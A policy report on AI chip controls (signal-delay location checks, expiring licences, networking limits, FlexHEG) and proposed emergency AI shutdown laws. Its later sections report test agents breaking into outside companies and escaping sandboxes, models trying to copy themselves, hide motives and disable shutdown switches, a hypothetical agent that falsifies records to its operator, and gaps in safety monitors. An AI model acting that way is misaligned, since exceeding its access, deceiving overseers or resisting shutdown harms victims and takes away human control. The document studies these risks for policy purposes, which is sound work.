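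Chips are easier to count at the factory than to follow afterwards. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Such estimates are rough because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Smuggling routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, according to Kondi (2026) in *Covert Compute*.

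American investigators have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker stops helping once a smuggler finds it, but a check built into the chip would go wherever the chip goes.

### Location verification by signal delay

A chip could report its position by GPS, but whoever holds it could feed it false satellite signals. Timing a signal is harder to fool because nothing travels faster than light. The check works as follows:

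1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and stops the timer.
4. If *t* milliseconds have passed, the chip is at most about 150*t* kilometres away.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds can be at most 300*t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* kilometres away. The chip is usually much closer than that, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer.

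Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 12 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,800 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and the mainland is further still, so the chip cannot be in either place, but the reply does not show whether it is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. A server near a border needs a much faster reply to rule out the other side. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Using servers in several places narrows down the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one.

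*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design paper from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software system for verifying chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or under $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips.

The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler cannot use a relay in Singapore to disguise a chip in Shanghai, because the signature has to travel from Shanghai and would arrive too late. But if the smuggler extracts the key, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer in the chip's place. Regulators must also be able to trust the servers and know where they are.

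A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The missing reply gives investigators a reason to visit the owner, but the chip keeps working. Location verification therefore provides only the first part of effective control, seeing the system's state, and only while the chip responds.

Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), including Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, compared signal timing with other ways to find diverted chips. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal timing met all four requirements. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and signal timing found at least as many diverted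 chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one.

That result makes timing the better first check, though CSET would still have inspectors follow up on suspicious cases. Feldgoise said that signal timing has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it may not distinguish neighbouring data centres. Timing also cannot show who is using a chip.

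Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that combines signal delay with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing on AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are estimated to have taken to China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

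### Licences that run out

A stronger control would stop the chip unless someone regularly renewed its permission to work. The idea is older than the current concern about AI. After ISIS captured American tanks and helicopters from the Iraqi army in 2014, Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* proposed that exported weapons expire on a set date unless they receive a coded signal from a satellite. Renewal would be automatic unless, for example, someone had stolen the weapons.

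Researchers at two American institutes, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), set out similar ideas for AI chips in 2024. Under a scheme called offline licensing:

1. A licensing authority issues a short message that names one chip and allows it a fixed amount of computation.
2. The authority adds a digital signature, which the chip can check but nobody else can forge.
3. The chip counts down its allowance as it works.
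4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator enters a new licence.

Counting computation avoids relying on a clock, which a user might stop by cutting the power. The operator can load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need to connect to the internet or report what it is doing. The authority disables the chip by withholding the next licence, so a thief gains nothing by disconnecting it. Deye could apparently block an inverter in a similar way, without sending it a command.

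The length of a licence determines how soon a refusal to renew it takes effect. Suppose each licence lasts a busy chip 90 days, and the renewal dates in a data centre are spread evenly. Someone who seizes the building would lose half the chips within 45 days and the rest within 90. With one-week licences, they would lose them all within a week. But if an attack or a fault put the licensing authority out of action for a week, every law-abiding user's chips would stop too.

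Buyers must also trust the authority to refuse renewal only for the agreed reasons. In terms of the hold-up models, each renewal gives the authority another chance to make demands.

No major chipmaker had announced an AI chip with such an export licence by late 2026. Checking a licence is relatively easy. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with extra functions that customers could pay to unlock. Making the check withstand a government laboratory with physical access to the chip would be much harder.

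### Limits on how chips connect

Training a large model takes many more closely connected chips than running it, so RAND researchers proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip opens fast connections only to certain partners. Before opening one, the chip requires proof of the other chip's identity, made with a secret key. It can reach chips outside its set only through a slow connection.

Suppose the chips in a training run compute for 10 seconds and then each exchange 100 gigabytes. At 900 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes about 0.1 seconds. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes 100 seconds, which makes the whole run take about eleven times as long.

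The set of chips has to be large enough for legitimate work. A limit of eight chips, for example, would be too small to run Kimi K3. The limit also works only if developers cannot reduce how much data their chips exchange, and one company has already reduced it.

The United States tried a cruder version of this idea in its export rules. From October 2022, the rules restricted powerful chips only if they also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections. A year later, the government restricted those chips too. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, partly by arranging the work so that the chips needed to communicate less.

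### Rules that several parties must approve

Any of these controls gives great power to whoever holds the signing key. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are meant to divide that power. In the design that James Petrie and three colleagues published in 2025, a second processor sits beside the AI chip and monitors it. This guarantee processor can enforce rules, such as a cap on the computation used in one training run, and prove to outsiders that the chip has followed them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and disables them if someone tries to open it. The design is open to inspection so that rival states can check it for hidden functions.

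The parties can change the rules later by signing an update together. If five states each hold a key and an update needs four signatures, any two states can block it. If the chips also need monthly permission from at least three of the five, at least three states must refuse to stop them all. Requiring permission from all five would let any single state stop the chips, which is the kind of multiple veto to avoid under Hart and Moore's theory.

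Scientific American considered giving the UN Security Council a switch for disabling exported weapons, and expected that vetoes would usually prevent its use. If AI chips instead needed a permission that expired unless every permanent member agreed to renew it, a single veto would stop them. States that want AI development to continue by default would therefore prefer the switch, while states that fear AI more than an interruption would prefer the expiring permission.

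The guarantee processor can enforce only rules it can check. It can count operations fairly easily, but it may not be able to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. FlexHEG also requires new hardware, and as of late 2026 it was still a research proposal.

### Tampering, stolen keys and old stock

| Mechanism | What it relies on | How its holder could defeat it | Status in late 2026 |
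|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | A key that stays in the chip, and honest servers | Extract the key, or disconnect the chip | In use through Fleet Intelligence |
| Expiring licence | An honest authority and a counter that nobody can reset | Reset the counter, or steal the signing key | On paper for AI chips |
| Networking limit | Locked connections | Unlock them, or train with less communication | Slower connections sold from 2022; fixed sets on paper |
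| FlexHEG | Several key holders and a sealed enclosure | Open the enclosure without setting it off | On paper |

The RTX 3060, a graphics card that Nvidia released in 2021, gives some idea of how users respond to such limits. Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which the card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks the company mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 mining software could restore the full speed. A well-designed licence would be much stronger than that limit, but the people who defeated the limit wanted modest mining profits, whereas a government might want to unlock thousands of chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

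Giving every chip its own key makes large-scale tampering expensive. Suppose a laboratory can extract one chip's key for $15,000. A smuggler might pay that for a single chip, but unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion. The licensing authority's signing key is a far better target, because a thief could use it to issue licences for every chip. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole two code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to sign malware. These were not the keys inside Nvidia's chips, but the theft shows that a leading chipmaker can lose signing keys.

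New locks also don't affect chips already in use unless their owners install an update, which a smuggler would refuse to do. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and no old chips wore out, unlocked chips would still supply half of it after one year and an eighth after three. Voltgrid News reports that the signed identity checks Nvidia's location tool relies on work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H200.

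### The quarrel over Nvidia's chips

Supporters at CNAS and RAND argue that controls built into chips could replace blunter restrictions on selling them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, proposes letting buyers outside China and Russia import more chips, up to about 1,700, if the additional ones have a "High Security" certificate. A certified chip might verify its location and meter its use. The proposal excludes China and Russia because they might get around the controls.

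Scientific American had already warned of a danger in this argument. Exporters who trust a switch may send more weapons abroad, and if the switch is easy to bypass, that is worse than having no switch.

Nvidia gave its strongest public answer in an August 2025 statement, which CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It accepted features like finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner controls them.

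Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and some turned to domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

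It is hard to say how much the fear of a switch contributed, because China already wanted to replace American chips. The United States later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that this did not appear to alter China's push for its own technology. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a newsletter relaying Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000, and smugglers still found customers.

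Companies and their government might disagree about whether American chips are worth the risk. If an American chip does twice as much work per dollar as a domestic one, a company that cares only about average output should buy it unless the chance of losing it exceeds 50 per cent. A government may reject a much smaller risk if it expects to lose the chips during a war, when it would need them most.

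Nvidia's objection applies much better to expiring licences than to location checks, which cannot stop a chip. But both need protected keys and software that the user cannot alter, so a buyer may reasonably fear that a government will ask for location checks first and expiring licences later.

Nvidia's position has since shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill containing them, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports his account.

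That decision came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began three days of hearings in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling on its own (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

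### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

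Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 it was one of three chip bills expected to go into the Senate's version (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the defence bill on 3 December (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026), so the Act was not yet law.

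The March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department could choose location pings, but it could also settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill does not require these audits to be unannounced, so a customer could prepare. For instance, an operator that has sold some of its chips could borrow replacements for the day.

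The bill does not create a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, or any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. But the clause only limits what the act requires, so it does not prevent a chipmaker from adding a switch or a later Congress from requiring one.

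Opponents of location tracking would rather monitor the buyers of chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* recommends stricter vetting of customers, tighter supervision of resellers and better monitoring of cloud services. These measures work on any generation of chip, but they depend on identifying the actual buyer behind a chain of intermediaries. Location checks could help by showing which sales to investigate.

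### A rule for the operator

A Chinese developer that can rent chips in another country does not need to smuggle them, and a location check will not detect the rental because the chips are where they belong. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore are a particular concern, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

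The rule reaches users through the company that serves them, as the June order against Anthropic's models did. The operator has to find out who its customers are and turn some away, or get a licence. Because the rule requires no change to the chip, it applies to old chips as easily as new ones, and there is no key to steal. A Chinese company may still rent through a front company, and an operator may prefer not to ask who is behind it.

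This rule lets American officials threaten a Malaysian data centre's future supply of chips, but not switch the data centre off. An operator that expects to buy new Nvidia chips every year has much more to lose than one that already has all it needs. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

Losing rented chips could hurt Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects that losing all access would double the gap between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could therefore also delay the open-weight models that operators outside China might keep as a fallback.

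## Laws and proposals for emergency AI shutdown

Most controls for AI chips have been proposed but not implemented, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous AI system today has to order someone to stop it. No American law was written for that purpose. After AI agents broke into other companies' computers, members of Congress and the governor of California proposed new shutdown powers in the second half of 2026.

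### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that the models were trying to get the answer sheets for the test. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that the roughly 700 agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

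Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The opinion piece *AI models are escaping their cages* notes that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas an outside contractor had left Anthropic's models connected to it by mistake.

OpenAI has since begun using an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff must then pause the agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, though OpenAI set this rule for itself and can change it. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

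The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had also shown that the government could use export law to get a model withdrawn in one evening. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) cites both events as background to the first House bill. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

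### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large providers to maintain the ability to stop their models running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The government could order them to use that ability. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill, which Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

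| Question | Terms of the bill |
|---|---|
| Who may order a stop? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what finding? | That a "covered incident" has occurred |
| What must stop? | Whatever is proportionate, from one account to the whole system |
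| How fast? | No fixed deadline, but the company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied |
| Who reviews the order? | The Secretary, if the company asks within 48 hours, and the D.C. Circuit, if it asks within 60 days |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations |
| Which companies does it cover? | Those that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a hosted AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop |
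| What is its status? | Before the House, which had not passed it by early December 2026 |

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
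- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The government could act on concealment alone, even if no one had been hurt. It could not act on a prediction alone, and events during structured testing do not count. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified, because it began in a test but the agents then left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of structured testing requires.

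The loss-of-control category is very broad, as it includes a system that acts against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". A government in a dispute with a provider could try to apply the category to a trained refusal, like those the D.C. Circuit counted against Anthropic.

Under the bill, an appeal does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer a request for reconsideration, and a request not answered in that time is denied. Only the company can appeal. A hospital that depends on the model is notified if practicable, but it has no right to a hearing.

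A fine of $20 million is more than 14 days' revenue for a provider that earns the minimum $500 million a year, but only about 15 per cent of one day's revenue for a provider that earns $50 billion. The largest companies could therefore afford to defy an order for a while. The Secretary must also offer a hearing before fining them, though the Attorney General could ask a court to compel them to comply sooner. The bill lacks the criminal penalties that back the export rules used in June.

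### Other proposals and one state law

Other recent proposals to require AI kill switches include Senate bill 5417 and the AI Emergency Button Act, which the Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced on 24 September. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that a third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, would instead have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on controlling AI agents. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

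California may move faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. Its preamble cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that worked together to defeat security measures. It also notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state.

Governor Newsom's AI executive order speeds up two new laws on independent testing and auditing of AI systems and asks for recommendations on how to shut down dangerous models, but it does not let anyone stop a model. One proposal under consideration was to place independent assessors inside AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed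 in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore get the first chance to act, which Lieu's bill does not require.

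California's plan would also require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Lieu's bill allows 15 days, so the government could be two weeks late with an emergency order unless it heard of the incident some other way.

None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

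Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers. As introduced, it would also have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The enacted law requires operators to write a risk management policy, which need not include a way to stop the system. Unlike the federal bill, it puts a duty on the power company or waterworks that uses the AI.

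The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The remark quoted in the title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, points to one difficulty, that the systems come from the United States. Britain could order data centres on its territory to shut down, or block British users' access to a foreign model. Neither step would stop the model elsewhere, and blocking access would leave Britain without a service that its rivals still had.

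### From the incident to the right switch

A shutdown order is useful only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET guide for policymakers, divides the problem into intervention levels, owners and actions. An intervention level is a layer at which someone can interrupt an AI system, from the chips and buildings up to the software and network connections. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control at that level, who may not be the technology's developer or legal owner. Each owner can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network company can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

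Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can take that action, and how to check that it worked. Suppose a freight company runs an AI agent on a server rented from a cloud company, and the agent uses a model hosted on the model provider's own servers. A hospital then notices strange logins to its billing system.

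1. **Find the source.** The hospital's records show the network address behind the logins. The address belongs to the cloud company, which traces it to the freight company's server.
2. **Choose the action.** The model provider can cancel the freight company's access key, and the cloud company can disconnect the one server. Either should stop the agent, and doing both guards against a mistake. Turning off the data centre would also work, but would stop thousands of other customers.
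3. **Reach the owners.** Somebody has to telephone the night staff at both companies and convince them that the request is genuine.
4. **Keep the evidence.** The cloud company copies the server's contents before deleting anything, so that investigators can find out what the agent did.
5. **Verify the stop.** The hospital checks that the logins have ended. The cloud company measures traffic with its own network equipment, because the agent could have falsified the server's records. Both companies look for other accounts the agent may have opened, and the hospital changes its passwords.

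The third step could easily take the longest. It may take only minutes if the companies and the authorities have already exchanged contacts and agreed on how to authenticate an order.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, retrains it for cyber operations and runs it on rented data-centre capacity. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. It keeps creating new credentials and feeds the firm false records, so the firm notices nothing.

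Colgan and colleagues go through the possible responses in order of severity. Revoking the agent's credentials fails because nobody has a complete list of them. The developer cannot switch off the model because it does not control the firm's copy. The data centre operator could shut down the machines, but it may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time. Cutting the site off from the internet requires reaching every company that connects it, and the agent can continue if even one connection is missed.

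Cutting off electricity is the last resort, but in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. They expect officials to disregard legal obstacles in a catastrophe, so these obstacles matter most when a system is moderately dangerous and its location is known.

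Lieu's bill would be little help in that case. The firm probably earns too little to be covered, and the developer, which may earn enough, cannot stop the copy. The data centre operator can stop it, but the Secretary may not give the operator orders unless it also sells a large AI system of its own. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

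### What a legal power would add

Companies can already switch off the models they host, and their contracts usually allow them to. Supporters of legislation argue that nothing requires companies to keep that ability. One supporter, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. As models spread across more data centres and more customers' software, a developer might lose the ability to shut them down without noticing. A mandatory shutdown test would reveal the problem before an emergency.

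A legal duty would also change how a company's managers decide whether to suspend a product. A provider that suspends its main product loses revenue immediately, while the harm from waiting may fall on other people, so its managers have a reason to wait for more evidence. An order takes the decision away from them, and the threat of one may persuade them to suspend the product before it is issued.

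Speed is a weaker argument than it looks, because people cannot use a switch until monitoring alerts them. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. A government relying on this monitoring would have missed 32 of the attacks at least once, even with perfect legal powers. The attacks were designed for the test, so the monitoring may do better against ordinary misbehaviour.

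Some supporters expect shutdown rules to help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible if the customer or provider controls the switch. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. But a switch that the American government controls may put off foreign customers, just as fear of a kill switch in Nvidia's chips put off customers in China.

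### Unclear triggers and costly mistakes

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill names an official, but the criticism is fair on the other two points, since "proportionate" action could mean almost anything and the loss-of-control category could cover a minor malfunction. Congress could narrow the bill by requiring officials to find serious and imminent harm and to explain why a smaller measure would not be enough.

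A shutdown could do more damage than the incident that prompted it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this objection furthest. If hospitals use a model to read scans, or a grid operator uses it to balance supply, an order to shut down the model stops that work too.

A shutdown is worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*, where *p* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, *H* is the harm the shutdown would prevent in that case, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. The figures below are invented, with *H* at $2 billion.

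| Order | Cost of the shutdown | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole model, with no fallback | $300 million | 15% |
| Stop the whole model, with fallbacks ready | $100 million | 5% |
| Suspend the 1 per cent of accounts involved | $3 million | 0.15% |

Narrow orders and fallbacks therefore reduce the damage from a false alarm and let officials act earlier, on weaker evidence. A narrow order is better only if it contains the incident. If the agent has already moved to other accounts, *H* for that order falls to almost zero.

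Lieu's bill partly accounts for this. Officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as the options of slowing a model down, restricting one of its capabilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Many of Anthropic's customers could use an earlier version in June, but an earlier version is a poor fallback if it has the same fault.

McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, and drills would show whether the plan works. A hospital could turn its AI system off for an hour on a quiet day and see whether staff can still read scans fast enough. Providers could practise suspending a small share of accounts, and officials could practise reaching the right people at night. The drills would interrupt some work, but that is far less harmful than discovering during an emergency that the fallback does not exist.

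### Abuse and the internet kill switch

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes or a service its opponents rely on. The United States had a similar debate about the internet. In 2010 Senator Joe Lieberman and two colleagues proposed letting the president declare a cyber emergency and order the operators of critical networks to take protective measures, for 30 days at a time. Critics called it an "internet kill switch". The proposal looked much worse after Egypt's government cut off nearly all the country's internet access for five days during mass protests in January 2011.

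The sponsors argued that their bill would limit presidential power. The Communications Act of 1934 already let a president close communication networks in wartime, and they wanted a more precise rule. Their 2011 version expressly denied the president authority to shut down the internet and let operators challenge their inclusion in court. Congress never passed it, so the broader 1934 power remained.

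The same argument applies to AI. The June order showed that the government could still act without a shutdown law. A law with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a route to court could be safer than what exists now. But it would protect companies only if officials had to use it instead of export controls, and Lieu's bill would add a second power alongside them.

Later judicial review is also a limited protection. A provider that wins its case after two months has still lost two months of business, and perhaps its customers. A better rule might let an order lapse after a few days unless a judge renews it. Officials could then act at once in an emergency but could not keep a company closed while the courts deliberated. Requiring several officials to approve each order would make abuse harder still, though it would slow the response somewhat. Some vendors could require multiple approvals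 for their own switches too.

### When copies have spread

An order to a provider cannot recall copies that run elsewhere. Lieu's bill covers companies that offer access to a model through a hosted service or similar means, so it does not cover developers that only publish model weights. A closed model might also escape. Semafor notes that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to train one.

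In a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer considers what governments could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The study is a preliminary exploration of three options, and all of them are poor:

- **A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground can damage electronics over a wide area. It would also disable hospitals, water pumps and vehicles, while shielded computers and those in other regions might survive.
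- **A global internet shutdown.** Thousands of independent network operators, in countries that may distrust one another, would have to disconnect together. The copies would keep running on their own machines and could resume contact when the networks returned.
- **A specialised AI that hunts the rogue one.** This would do the least damage if it worked, but someone would have to build and test it in advance. A program able to enter computers all over the world and delete software could also get out of control, or fall into the hands of an attacker.
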